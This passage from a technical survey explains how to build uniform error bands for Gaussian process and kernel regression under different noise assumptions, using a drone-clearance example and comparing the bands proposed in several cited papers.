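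Nearly a third of the 0.063 half-width is unnecessary. With 100 readings at the same setting, σ̃ is 0.0001, so the limited-data part can be 0.0002 instead of Bσ = 0.02. Keeping σ̃ in the band reduces the half-width to 0.043 without adding assumptions.

The determinant depends heavily on where the readings are taken. If the engineer takes each of the 100 readings at a different setting, with the settings so far apart that K is nearly the identity matrix, ln det(I + K/λ) rises from 9.2 to 461.5, and β rises to 23.7. At each measured setting, σ is about 0.1, so the half-width is 2.36. The norm bound alone confines f to values between −2 and 2 before any measurement, so the band is too wide to be useful at these settings, even though each has a reading with a noise level of 0.1.

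The loss comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. S measures how well the model can fit the noise in all 100 readings together. The band allows for this total at every input, even though at each of the isolated settings only the noise in that setting's own reading matters.

### From information gain to a computable band

Half the logarithm of the determinant, ½ ln det(I + K/λ), is the *information gain* of the readings. Under the GP model with Gaussian noise of variance λ, it is the mutual information between the readings and f, which measures how much the readings reduce the uncertainty about f. In the example, the information gain is 4.6 for 100 readings at one setting and 231 for 100 readings at settings far apart from each other.

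Earlier bands used the *maximum information gain* γ, the largest value that any choice of n inputs in the domain could produce. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues trace the first band of the form βσ(x) for a fixed function to Srinivas and colleagues (2010), who assumed bounded noise. Their subject was bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and receives a noisy reward. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) extended the approach to sub-Gaussian noise and reduced the numerical constants. For λ ≥ 1 and a positive definite kernel, their factor is

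β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Bandit theory has to use a quantity like γ because the theory predicts an algorithm's total loss before the algorithm has chosen any inputs. But γ is impractical for computing a band. Finding the worst set of n inputs is hard, and the published upper bounds for standard kernels describe how γ grows for large n but do not give its value when n is, say, 50. Even an exact γ would make the band wider than necessary for a tuning run that stays in one corner of the domain, since γ allows for inputs spread as widely as possible.

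Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe observed that a controller designed after the data collection does not need a prediction of this kind. By then the inputs are known, and a computer can evaluate the determinant directly. They modified Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof accordingly and computed β for 50 readings on [−1, 1], with a norm bound of 2, a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and λ = 0.5. For a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.2, they reported average values of

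| δ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.67 | 4.88 |

A thousandfold reduction in the permitted failure probability widens the band by only 16%, because δ enters through the square root of a logarithm.

These values are too low for the guarantee to apply, because the final formula omits a factor of 1/√λ that appears in the middle of their proof. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues include the factor in their later version. With this correction, the same data give a β of at least 5.1 for δ = 0.1 and at least 6.1 for δ = 0.0001. The corrected bands are wider, so they would also have had no violations in the tests.

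For λ ≤ 1, the corrected formula agrees with the one derived from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, and for larger λ the thesis formula gives a slightly smaller β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have seldom used the older result, which others have since rediscovered.

### A grid for functions drawn from the prior

The other way to cover infinitely many inputs is to start with a finite grid over the domain. The proof bounds the error at each grid point, adds up the failure probabilities, and then shows that the error and its bound change little between neighbouring points. The user needs to know how many points the grid would have, but never has to evaluate the model on them because the grid is used only in the proof.

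Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche assume that f is a draw from the GP prior and that the noise is Gaussian with variance λ. Given the data, the error at any input x is then normally distributed and exceeds √(2 ln(M/δ))·σ(x) with probability at most δ/M. The probability that the error exceeds this bound at one or more of M grid points is therefore at most δ.

Let τ be the largest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. Between the two, f changes by at most L_f·τ and μ by at most L_μ·τ, where L_f and L_μ are Lipschitz constants (upper limits on the slope). The standard deviation changes by at most some amount ω(τ). The band for the whole domain has half-width

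√(2 ln(M/δ))·σ(x) + (L_f + L_μ)τ + √(2 ln(M/δ))·ω(τ).

Lederer and colleagues give formulas for L_μ and ω(τ) that depend only on the data and the kernel. For a cube with edge r in d dimensions, a grid with M ≤ (1 + √d·r/(2τ))ᵈ points suffices. Engineers often know the remaining constant, L_f, from a simplified physical model. If they do not, the prior implies one with high probability, provided the kernel is smooth enough.

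The grid must be very fine to keep the gap terms small, because the bound on ω(τ) shrinks only with √τ and grows with the number of readings. Such a grid is feasible in the proof because the multiplier grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of grid points. In a simulated example on a two-dimensional domain, 10 units by 8, Lederer and colleagues set τ to 10⁻⁸. With δ = 0.01, a grid of 10¹⁸ points gives a multiplier of only 9.6. The Lipschitz constant they derived from the prior was 10 to 100 times too large, but this hardly mattered with such a small τ.

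Because of the same slow growth, the band shrinks to zero everywhere as data accumulate if σ falls somewhat faster than 1/√(ln n). For a squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, Lederer and colleagues put the required rate at (ln n)^(−(d+1)/2) for the band of Chowdhury and Gopalan and (ln n)^(−d/2−2) for that of Srinivas and colleagues. Both rates depend on d through the maximum information gain.

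This guarantee averages over functions, so for a particular function the band may fail with probability much higher than δ, as the pointwise intervals did for f(0) = 3. A guarantee based on a norm bound holds for every function with norm at most B.

Lederer and colleagues regard their assumption, that the function is a draw from the prior, as weaker than a bound B on its RKHS norm. The RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, while draws from the prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The user also does not have to supply B. However, the prior gives some of these functions a tiny probability, and the guarantee provides almost no assurance for them. For a drone with one fixed clearance function, the engineer has to decide whether it is easier to defend the claim that the function is a typical draw from the chosen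 prior or the claim that its norm is at most B.

### A grid for a fixed function

Teutsch and colleagues combined the grid with the norm bound. For a fixed f the term Bσ̃(x) already holds everywhere, so only the noise part needs a grid. At each grid point it is a weighted sum of sub-Gaussian variables, for which the pointwise bound is available. For a single data set, the half-width is

η(x) = Bσ̃(x) + R·√(2 ln(4Z/δ))·‖w(x)‖ + Δ,

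where Z is the number of grid points and Δ covers the gaps. Half of δ pays for misses on the grid and the other half for the gaps.

The gap term comes from changes in the norm ‖w(x)‖ and in the weighted sum of the noise between an input and its nearest grid point. Both changes are small if the kernel is continuous enough. If the kernel is Lipschitz with constant L and the nearest grid point is at most ζ away, each entry of k(x) changes by at most Lζ, so the weighted noise sum changes by at most Lζ times the sum of the absolute entries of (K + λI)⁻¹ε. Each of these entries is again a weighted sum of sub-Gaussian noise, so a bound with probability 1 − δ/2 follows as before.

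The published expression for Δ relies on the matrix (K + λI)⁻¹ never increasing the length of a vector. This always holds for λ ≥ 1, but for a smaller λ the matrix can increase the length by a factor of up to 1/λ, so the second part of Δ must be multiplied by 1/λ. The resulting increase in Δ is easy to offset with a finer grid.

With δ = 0.001, a grid of 10⁴ points gives a multiplier √(2 ln(4Z/δ)) of about 5.9. Refining the grid to 10⁶ points, which in one dimension makes the spacing a hundred times smaller, raises the multiplier by 12%, to about 6.6. More dimensions require more points, but the multiplier again grows only modestly. For a cube with edge 10 and ζ = 0.001, it is 5.8 in one dimension and 8.4 in three.

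Coverage at all times requires a somewhat wider band. The proof assigns the t-th data set a share δ/πₜ of the failure probability, with πₜ chosen so that the shares add up to δ, for example πₜ = π²t²/6. At t = 1,000 and with 10⁴ grid points, this choice raises the multiplier from 5.9 to 8.0. If the run has a known maximum length T, setting πₜ = T is enough.

### Which band is narrower

The drone example shows where the two constructions differ. The table uses B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, as before. The grid has 10⁴ points and is used for a single data set. The table's figures leave out the grid's small gap term.

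| Situation at x | Self-normalised band, βσ(x) | Grid band |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 readings at x | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| One reading at x, 99 at distant inputs | 2.36 | 0.57 |
| All 100 readings at one distant input | 6.3 | 2.0 |

In the last row the weights at x are zero, so the grid band has no noise allowance there and reduces to the norm bound. The self-normalised band still multiplies σ(x) = 1 by a factor that mostly accounts for noise. Where all the readings lie at x, the bands have similar widths, and the self-normalised band with σ̃ in its first term is the narrowest, at 0.043.

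Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also proposed a third band for independent noise and inputs fixed in advance. It needs neither a determinant nor a grid. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the weighted noise sum by ‖w(x)‖·‖ε‖, and a concentration inequality bounds the length of the noise vector, which gives the half-width

Bσ(x) + R‖w(x)‖·√(n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The noise allowance vanishes far from the data, as it should, but the noise vector gets longer with every reading. For δ = 0.001, the square root rises from 6.4 after 10 readings to 12.9 after 100 and 34 after 1,000.

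Teutsch and colleagues compared all three bands in simulation. They drew up to 1,000 inputs uniformly from [0, 10]ᵈ, for d = 1, 2 and 3, and repeated this 100 times. The kernel was exp(−‖x − x'‖²), with B = 5, δ = 0.001 and √λ = R. They adjusted each band to hold at all times, fixed the gap term at 0.001 and measured its size by integrating its half-width over the domain. In one dimension, they also varied the noise, using bounded noise with limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

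With few readings, the band based on the length of the noise vector was sometimes the smallest, by up to 7.5% on average. As data accumulated, its growth with √n made it much worse, and the grid band became the smallest. The grid band was smaller than the self-normalised band in all these settings, and its advantage increased with the dimension, even though only the grid band's multiplier depends explicitly on the dimension. This is because 1,000 readings leave most of a three-dimensional cube with edge 10 unexplored, and in unexplored regions the self-normalised band is widened to allow for noise that does not affect the prediction.

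Further experiments fit this explanation. The grid band's advantage grew with shorter length-scales, which leave more of the domain unexplored. With a linear kernel in one dimension, where the only unknown is a slope, the self-normalised band and the sub-Gaussian grid band were about equally large. The size of the gap term made little difference as long as it was small.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Teutsch and colleagues print a formula for the self-normalised band with 2 ln det(I + K/λ) where it should have ln det(I + K/λ). If they also used this formula in their plots, the band's noise term was up to 41% too wide. Both rival bands also use Bσ(x), though σ̃(x) would work equally well. Correcting these points would narrow the gap, but the rival bands would still include a noise allowance in unexplored regions.

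The simulation's inputs were random and independent of the noise, so it did not test the self-normalised band's main strength, which is handling inputs chosen based on earlier readings. Teutsch and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed. If an algorithm chooses them based on earlier readings, the weights wᵢ(x) depend on the noise, and the weighted sum may no longer be sub-Gaussian with parameter R‖w(x)‖. Dividing δ among the time steps does not help, because the bound can fail within a single step. In Hu and Simchi-Levi's construction, the error divided by σ grows like a power of n, so it eventually exceeds a multiplier that grows only like √(ln n).

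An engineer who collects data on a fixed schedule and then designs a controller can therefore use the grid band. The engineer can also compute the grid band and the self-normalised band with δ/2 each and take the narrower one at every input. A drone that selects its next setting from the results of its last flights needs the self-normalised band, which has wider margins.

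## What the guarantee assumes about random noise

The grid band and the self-normalised band both contain the constant R. Both proofs assume that the noise averages to zero, rarely takes very large values and does not carry over from one reading to the next. If the real noise breaks one of these conditions, the coverage guarantee no longer applies, but the formula still returns a half-width and the user cannot detect the problem from the output.

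### A sensor that reads too high

The definition of sub-Gaussian noise implies that the noise has zero mean. If the noise has a mean b > 0, then E[exp(sε)] is at least exp(sb), which exceeds the definition's bound of exp(s²R²/2) for every s between 0 and 2b/R², so no value of R satisfies the definition. In the betting argument behind the self-normalised band, a gambler who picks such an s plays a favourable game, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the gambler's fortune.

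Teutsch and colleagues assume that the user knows the mean of the noise and subtracts it. An unknown offset is more dangerous. Suppose the drone's distance sensor reads 0.05 too high on every flight, and the rest of the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The engineer measures one setting repeatedly, with k(x, x) = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.01 as before. The prediction settles on f(x) + 0.05 while the self-normalised half-width keeps shrinking:

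| Readings | Half-width βσ(x) | Probability that the band contains f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.088 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.063 | 90% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.032 | 0.02% |

After about 200 readings the half-width drops below the offset, and from then on the band is narrow and looks valid but is centred on the wrong value. The problem gets worse with more data, and after 1,000 readings the lower edge typically lies 0.029 above the true clearance. The algorithm could then certify a setting that falls short of the threshold h by that amount. An offset in the other direction would only make the algorithm too cautious about this constraint.

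Calibrating the sensor against a known distance can reveal the offset, but repeating the measurement cannot, because an unbiased sensor would produce the same readings at a setting with clearance f(x) + 0.05. If calibration guarantees that the remaining offset is at most b, then by the error split it shifts the prediction by at most b(|w₁(x)| + … + |wₙ(x)|), and the half-width must grow by that amount. In the example this adds 0.05 to the half-width, which then never falls below 0.05.

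### How heavy the tails are

The proofs also rely on E[exp(sε)] being finite and small, which is a condition on the tails of the noise. Teutsch and colleagues distinguish four classes, each of which contains the one before it:

- Bounded noise never exceeds a limit m in absolute value. The rounding error of a digital sensor is an example.
- Sub-Gaussian noise, the class assumed so far, includes thermal noise in a resistor.
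- Sub-exponential noise satisfies E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²ν²/2) only for |s| < 1/α, with two parameters ν and α. Its tails may decay as slowly as an exponential function. Some hyperbolic distributions that describe errors in wind-power forecasts have this property.
- Noise with finite variance needs no exponential moments at all. The log-normal distribution, which economists use for company sizes, is an example.

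For zero-mean, independent noise and fixed inputs, they derive a noise term for each class. Write U = 2 ln(4Z/δ), where Z is again the number of grid points, w_max(x) for the largest absolute weight at x, and σ_ε for the standard deviation of the noise. For a single data set, and without the small gap term, the noise terms are:

| What the user knows | Noise term at x | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
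| Limit m | m√U·‖w(x)‖ | Hoeffding |
| Limit m and σ_ε | σ_ε√U·‖w(x)‖ + mU·w_max(x)/3 | Bernstein |
| Sub-Gaussian parameter R | R√U·‖w(x)‖ | Hoeffding, sub-Gaussian form |
| Sub-exponential ν and α | larger of ν√U·‖w(x)‖ and αU·w_max(x) | Bernstein |
| σ_ε only | σ_ε√(2Z/δ)·‖w(x)‖ | Chebyshev |

Hoeffding's inequality treats noise with limit m as sub-Gaussian with R = m, even if most errors are far smaller than m. In Bernstein's inequality, the main term is multiplied by the standard deviation instead, and m appears only in a second term that shrinks faster as readings accumulate. With m = 0.1, σ_ε = 0.02, 10⁴ grid points and δ = 0.001, U is 35 and √U is 5.9. For 100 equally weighted readings at x, the noise term is then 0.059 under Hoeffding and 0.024 under Bernstein. With fewer than about six readings, the Hoeffding term is smaller. The user may take the smaller of the two at every input,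 since the comparison depends only on the weights and not on the noise. In simulations by Teutsch and colleagues, the Bernstein version helped mainly in one dimension with many readings, where no single weight dominates.

The sub-exponential term is the larger of two expressions because the proof requires a value of s from a limited range. For moderate deviations, the best s lies in that range, and the bound grows with √U, as it does for Gaussian noise. For large deviations, the best s lies outside the range, so the proof uses the value at its edge, and the bound grows with U instead. This makes little difference when many readings share the weight, because w_max(x) is then much smaller than ‖w(x)‖.

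These terms require the inputs to be fixed in advance. For inputs chosen using earlier readings, *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the self-normalised approach to noise that satisfies a Bernstein condition, or equivalently has a sub-exponential tail.

### When only the variance is known

For log-normal noise, E[exp(sε)] is infinite for every s > 0, so the exponential argument fails. Chebyshev's inequality still applies, and it shows that the weighted noise sum exceeds c in absolute value with probability at most σ_ε²‖w(x)‖²/c². Allowing each of the Z grid points a failure probability of δ/(2Z) gives the multiplier √(2Z/δ). With 10⁴ grid points and δ = 0.001, this multiplier is about 4,500, compared with about 6 for sub-Gaussian noise.

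Suppose an engineer wants a noise term of 0.05 at one setting, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with R = 0.1, about 140 readings at that setting are enough. If the engineer knows only the variance, the formula requires 80 million. Using a hundred times as many grid points then also makes the multiplier ten times larger, while under the sub-Gaussian assumption refining the grid matters much less.

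Some of this extra width is unavoidable as long as the prediction is a weighted sum of the readings. At a single input chosen in advance, Chebyshev's multiplier is √(1/δ), or about 32 for δ = 0.001, compared with 3.9 for sub-Gaussian noise. For example, noise that is zero except for a spike of ±31.6 once in 100,000 readings on average has a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of a spike among 100 readings is about 0.001, and a spike shifts their average by 0.316, which equals Chebyshev's limit.

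The remaining factor of about 140 comes from adding up failure probabilities over the grid, and a different proof can avoid much of it. The self-normalised band bounds the noise everywhere using one number, S² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε. For uncorrelated noise and fixed inputs, the mean of S² is at most σ_ε² times the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹. By Markov's inequality, S² exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. For 100 readings at one setting, the trace is about 1 and the noise term is 0.32, compared with 45 when failure probabilities are added over the grid. This is still five times the sub-Gaussian value. Teutsch and colleagues suggest accepting pointwise coverage instead, which gives a weaker safety guarantee.

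### Cutting off large readings

A different estimator can do better than a plain weighted sum. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, set every reading whose absolute value exceeds a level b to zero and then compute the usual prediction. They cite delays in data networks and price fluctuations as sources of heavy tails.

After the cut, all readings lie between −b and b, so the tools for bounded noise apply. But the cut also shifts their mean. Wherever |y| > b, |y| is smaller than y²/b, so the shift is at most E[y²]/b per reading. A low level makes the noise small and the shift large, and a high level does the opposite. If v is an upper limit on E[y²], their level at the t-th reading is bₜ = √v·t^(1/4), and the scaling factor becomes

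β = B + (3bₜ/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The method also works if the variance is infinite, provided some moment of y of order greater than 1 has a known bound. The level then grows faster with t.

Truncation needs a bound on f because the algorithm receives only y = f(x) + ε and cannot truncate ε alone. Since the noise has mean zero, E[y²] = f(x)² + σ_ε², so bounding E[y²] requires a bound on |f(x)| as well as on the noise variance. The norm bound already implies |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x), so the bound on |f(x)| need not be additional knowledge about the function, although Teutsch and colleagues count it as such.

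Truncation still gives a wide band because of the size of f. With B = 2 and k(x, x) = 1, √v is 2.0025 for a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 2.00003 for one of 0.01, so a sensor ten times as precise barely narrows the band. After 100 readings at one setting, with λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the half-width is about 8, while the norm bound alone gives 2.

Heavy tails need not lead to such poor results in the long run. Chowdhury and Gopalan also truncate weighted readings within a finite-dimensional approximation of the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, the total loss of the resulting optimisation algorithm grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) lists further robust estimators, including the median of means. This method splits repeated readings into groups,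 averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so one extreme reading distorts only one average. In synthetic examples, Tokmak and colleagues safely optimised functions under heavy-tailed noise whose distribution varied with the input. They used scenario programming, which replaces a probabilistic requirement with requirements on many random samples.

### A comparison under chi-squared noise

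A simulation by Teutsch and colleagues shows how much it helps to know the right noise class. The noise was 0.01 times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, minus its mean. It is skewed and sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian, and its standard deviation is 0.014. The unknown function had a one-dimensional input between −2 and 2, with B = 1 and δ = 0.001. They measured each band's size by integrating its half-width.

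The sub-exponential band was less than a hundredth the size of Chowdhury and Gopalan's truncation band and less than a tenth the size of the grid-based truncation band of Teutsch and colleagues. The Chebyshev band was smaller than Chowdhury and Gopalan's at first, though it uses only the variance, but it grew faster as data accumulated. It grows because it must hold at all times. With πₜ = π²t²/6, its multiplier rises in proportion to t, while averaging reduces the weights only in proportion to 1/√t. With either the Chebyshev band or Chowdhury and Gopalan's, a controller in the same study never found an action it could certify.

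The comparison is somewhat biased against truncation. It uses the limit |f| < 2, although B = 1 implies |f| ≤ 1, and this roughly doubles the cut-off level. The printed formula for Chowdhury and Gopalan's band also doubles the determinant term, as the formula for the self-normalised band does, which increases the noise term by up to 41%. Correcting both would make their band at most 2.8 times smaller, so it would still be more than an order of magnitude larger than the sub-exponential band. The sub-exponential band may also have been wider than necessary, since the printed parameter is ν² = 0.04 and 0.0004 is enough for the chi-squared noise.

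### Noise that depends on earlier noise

The proof of the grid band uses independence to combine the readings. When the noise is independent, the expectation of exp(s(w₁(x)ε₁ + … + wₙ(x)εₙ)) splits into a product with one factor per reading, and the squares of the parameters add up to R²‖w(x)‖².

This step only requires the noise to be *conditionally* sub-Gaussian, as in the proof of the self-normalised band. This means that, whatever has happened before, the next error has mean zero and tails within R. A sensor may get noisier as it warms up, as long as its noise stays within R, but its readings must not drift upwards. The proof averages over the last error first, with all earlier ones held fixed, then over the one before it, and so on.

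The condition on the noise is separate from the condition on the inputs. In *Open Problem*, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) call a design offline if the inputs are independent of all the noise, and online if each input may depend on earlier readings. Teutsch and colleagues extend the grid band to conditionally sub-Gaussian noise, but only for offline designs.

As a compromise, the algorithm can work in batches, choosing all inputs of a batch before it begins, so that a band for fixed inputs holds within the batch. Vakili and colleagues point out that the GP must start afresh with each batch. The noise in the old readings influenced the choice of the new inputs, so if the GP kept those readings, its weights would again depend on the noise. Each band therefore ignores all data from earlier batches. The batches also have to share the failure probability δ.

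Even the conditional form can be hard to satisfy in practice, as Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*. A gust that lasts for several flights, for example, disturbs all of them in the same direction, so the last error helps to predict the next one. The band in that paper assumes only a limit on the noise's total energy.

For fixed inputs and correlated sub-Gaussian noise, Teutsch and colleagues replace R² with a matrix C that plays the role of a covariance matrix. It has to satisfy

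E[exp(a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ)] ≤ exp(aᵀCa/2) for every vector a.

The weighted noise sum is then sub-Gaussian with parameter √(w(x)ᵀCw(x)), which replaces R‖w(x)‖ in the noise term. In the gap term, the square root of C's largest eigenvalue replaces R. Independent noise corresponds to C = R²I. A user who doesn't know the correlations exactly can replace C with any matrix that exceeds it by a positive semidefinite matrix.

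Even a weak correlation matters if all readings share it. Let every pair of errors have correlation ρ, and let n readings at one setting have equal weights 1/n. Then

w(x)ᵀCw(x) = R²·((1 − ρ)/n + ρ).

With ρ = 0.1 and 100 readings, the noise term is 3.3 times as large as for independent noise, and the parameter stays at or above √ρ·R, or 0.32R, however much data is collected. Correlation that fades with time is less harmful. If neighbouring errors have correlation 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, the noise term still tends to zero, although it is eventually about 4.4 times as large as for independent noise.

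An engineer who ignores the shared correlation gets a band that fails more often as data accumulate. For Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.1 and the constants of the drone example, the self-normalised band misses the true value at the measured setting with probability 6% after 100 readings and 51% after 1,000. The sensor offset is the limiting case of a correlation that never fades. If the offset is drawn at random, say from a production line whose sensor offsets average zero, it adds a constant to every entry of C. The guarantee then averages over sensors, and a particular sensor may have a larger offset than the band allows for.

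### The constants R and λ

The guarantee holds only if the constant R is a true upper limit on the noise parameter. Overestimating R widens the band but keeps the guarantee, and Teutsch and colleagues note that the same is true of the parameters of the other noise classes. Suppose there are 100 well-separated settings with 100 readings each, Gaussian noise with R = 0.1, and a grid band with 10⁴ points and δ = 0.001. If the engineer enters too low a value, R = 0.05, the band extends 2.96 standard deviations to either side at each setting, and the chance of at least one miss is about a quarter.

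The sample standard deviation of test readings is not a safe substitute for R. For example, noise that is zero in 99% of readings and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, but its smallest valid R is about 0.31. In half of all test runs with 69 readings, the noise is zero every time, so the sample standard deviation is zero too.

*Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from an upper limit on the noise level and lowers it whenever the readings justify a smaller one. The error bands hold at all times, provided the initial limit is correct. In one experiment, the initial limit was 1 and the true noise level was 0.1, and the bands narrowed as readings accumulated.

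The number λ in the GP formulas, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues call the nominal noise variance, carries no such obligation. Any positive value that the user fixes beforehand will do. For 100 readings at one setting, with R = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the self-normalised half-widths are:

| λ | β | σ(x) | βσ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.0995 | 0.236 |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 0.0100 | 0.063 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 0.0010 | 0.050 |

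All three bands are valid, and the one with λ equal to the real noise variance of 0.01 is not the narrowest. A small λ makes σ(x) small, but the factor R/√λ in β grows to compensate. If a user lowers λ but keeps β fixed at 2, the band narrows without any new information. The user may choose λ to minimise the half-width if the inputs are fixed in advance, because the half-width then does not depend on the noise. If an algorithm chooses the inputs from earlier readings, or if the user fits λ to the measured values, λ depends on the noise and the proof for a fixed λ no longer applies.

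## Bands for noise that is only known to be bounded

The manufacturer of a distance sensor may guarantee that no reading is off by more than 5 cm, without guaranteeing that the errors average to zero or that they are unrelated to each other. The bands in the last two sections need such guarantees. Control engineers use *set-membership estimation* to derive a different kind of band, for which a limit on the error is enough. They keep every function that the data do not rule out, and the band runs from the lowest to the highest value of those functions at each point.

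### Every function that fits the data

Let m be the limit on the noise, so that |εᵢ| ≤ m. The engineer considers all functions f with

‖f‖ ≤ B and |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ m for every reading i.

At each input x, the band runs from the lowest to the highest value f(x) that any of these functions takes. If B and m are true limits, the real clearance function is one of the candidates, so it lies inside the band at every input. This guarantee has no failure probability δ. It holds however an algorithm chooses its inputs, even if the errors are correlated or the sensor has a constant offset, as long as m allows for that offset.

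For example, take one reading y₁ = 2 at x₁ = 0, with m = 0.5, B = 3 and the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1. The band runs from 1.5 to 2.5 at x = 0 and from −1.16 to 3 at x = 1. The norm bound alone limits f(1) to at most 3, and the reading does not lower that limit. This is because the function 3k(·, 1) has norm 3 and equals 3 at x = 1, and its value at x = 0 is 1.82, which is within 0.5 of the reading.

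Each new reading adds a condition, so the set of candidates can only shrink and the band never widens. If no candidate is left, B or m was too small. Candidates may remain even when B or m is too small, but the true function may not be among them.

### Closed-form bands

Finding the edges exactly requires an optimisation at every input. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, derived a formula instead. It extends a known result for noise-free readings. Let p be the function of smallest norm that passes through all the readings, and let σ₀(x) be the GP's standard deviation with λ = 0. The difference f − p is orthogonal to p, so ‖f‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖f − p‖². The readings thus account for part of the norm that B allows, and the half-width is

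σ₀(x)·√(B² − ‖p‖²).

Exact readings of 2 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1 give ‖p‖² = 4.07. With B = 3, the half-width at x = 2 is then 1.64, 26% less than Bσ₀(x). If all readings are zero, p is zero and the half-width is Bσ₀(x).

With noise, the half-width around the usual prediction μ(x) has three terms:

σ₀(x)·√(B² − c) + m(|u₁(x)| + … + |uₙ(x)|) + |p(x) − μ(x)|, with u(x) = K⁻¹k(x).

Here p passes through the noisy readings, and c is the smallest squared norm of any function that stays within m of every reading. Computing c takes one convex optimisation per data set. The second term is the most the noise can shift p(x), and the third is the distance from p to the smoother prediction μ.

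The matrix K⁻¹ causes trouble when two inputs are close together. With readings at 0 and 0.1, the weights u for the prediction at x = 1 are −5.7 and 6.4, so a noise limit of 0.1 adds 1.2 to the half-width. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, avoid the inverse by using the ordinary GP weights w(x). Their half-width is

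σ(x)·√(B² − c′) + m(|w₁(x)| + … + |wₙ(x)|),

where c′ is the smallest value of (y − ε)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(y − ε) for any noise vector ε within the limits. With λ = 0.01, the absolute weights in the example add up to 4.0 instead of 12.1. In return, the standard deviation in the first term rises from 0.48 to 0.69. Where Bσ̃(x) from the error split is smaller than this first term, the user can put it in the term's place, since both bound the same quantity with certainty.

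### The exact band for a limit on each reading

Both formulas add the worst effect of the noise on the norm to its worst effect on the prediction, although a single noise vector usually can't produce both. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) computes the exact edges. By the same orthogonality argument as for kernel ridge regression, the function with the highest value at x is a weighted sum of bumps, one at each of the n data points and one at x. Its values at these n + 1 inputs determine it, so the search over all functions reduces to a finite problem. The upper edge is the largest value at x that satisfies one quadratic constraint for the norm and simple limits at the data points. Finding it is a convex problem, and the lower edge requires solving a second one.

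A solver that stops early on this problem returns a value below the true maximum, which would make the band too narrow. Scharnhorst and colleagues therefore also give the dual problem, a minimisation that has the same optimal value under a mild condition. Every feasible point of the dual gives a valid upper edge, so stopping early only makes the band wider than necessary. The dual also does not require K⁻¹.

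They tested the bands on a function of two variables, 1 − 0.8z₁² + z₂ + 8 sin(0.8z₂), whose values span about 116 on the square from −10 to 10. There were 100 readings, either on a regular grid or at random inputs, and B was 1,200. They also computed an older probabilistic GP band with 99% confidence. The average distances between the upper and lower edges were:

| Inputs and noise limit | Exact band | Closed-form band | GP band |
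|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, m = 1 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 605 |
| Random, m = 1 | 14.6 | 64.8 | 643 |
| Grid, m = 5 | 20.3 | 49.2 | 1,090 |
| Random, m = 5 | 40.0 | 312 | 1,117 |

The GP band is several times wider than the function's whole range, mainly because of the term Bσ(x); its treatment of noise contributes little. When Scharnhorst and colleagues doubled B, the GP band on the grid with m = 1 widened from 605 to 1,205, so Bσ(x) accounts for about 600 of the original 605. The same change widened the exact band only from 6.2 to 8.5.

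A better choice of λ would improve the GP band considerably. The noise variance in this test was 0.15, and the average σ(x), inferred from the figures, was 0.25. The self-normalised band allows any λ, and a value a hundred times smaller than the noise variance would bring σ(x) below 0.04 at every measured input while raising β by at most about a fifth. So the table is good evidence that the exact band is better than the closed-form one, but weak evidence against probabilistic bands in general.

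The choice between the exact and the closed-form band can determine whether a plan passes a safety check. Scharnhorst and colleagues tested both bands on a simulated chemical reactor. An optimiser planned control sequences without accounting for model error, and the researchers then computed a box around the two predicted concentrations at each step. The boxes' average area was 0.074 with the exact band and 0.178 with the closed-form band. For one sequence, a closed-form box extended below the lowest permitted concentration, so only the exact band could certify that sequence as safe.

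### A limit on the total noise energy

Sometimes the engineer has a limit on the sum of the squared errors, ε₁² + … + εₙ² ≤ E², called the noise energy. Lahr and colleagues solved this case exactly in their 2025 paper. The upper edge at x is the answer to the following problem:

maximise f(x) over all f and ε, subject to

- f(xᵢ) + εᵢ = yᵢ for every i,
- ‖f‖² ≤ B²,
- ε₁² + … + εₙ² ≤ E².

They first relax the two limits into one. Pick any number s > 0, divide the energy limit by s² and add it to the norm limit:

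‖f‖² + (ε₁² + … + εₙ²)/s² ≤ B² + E²/s².

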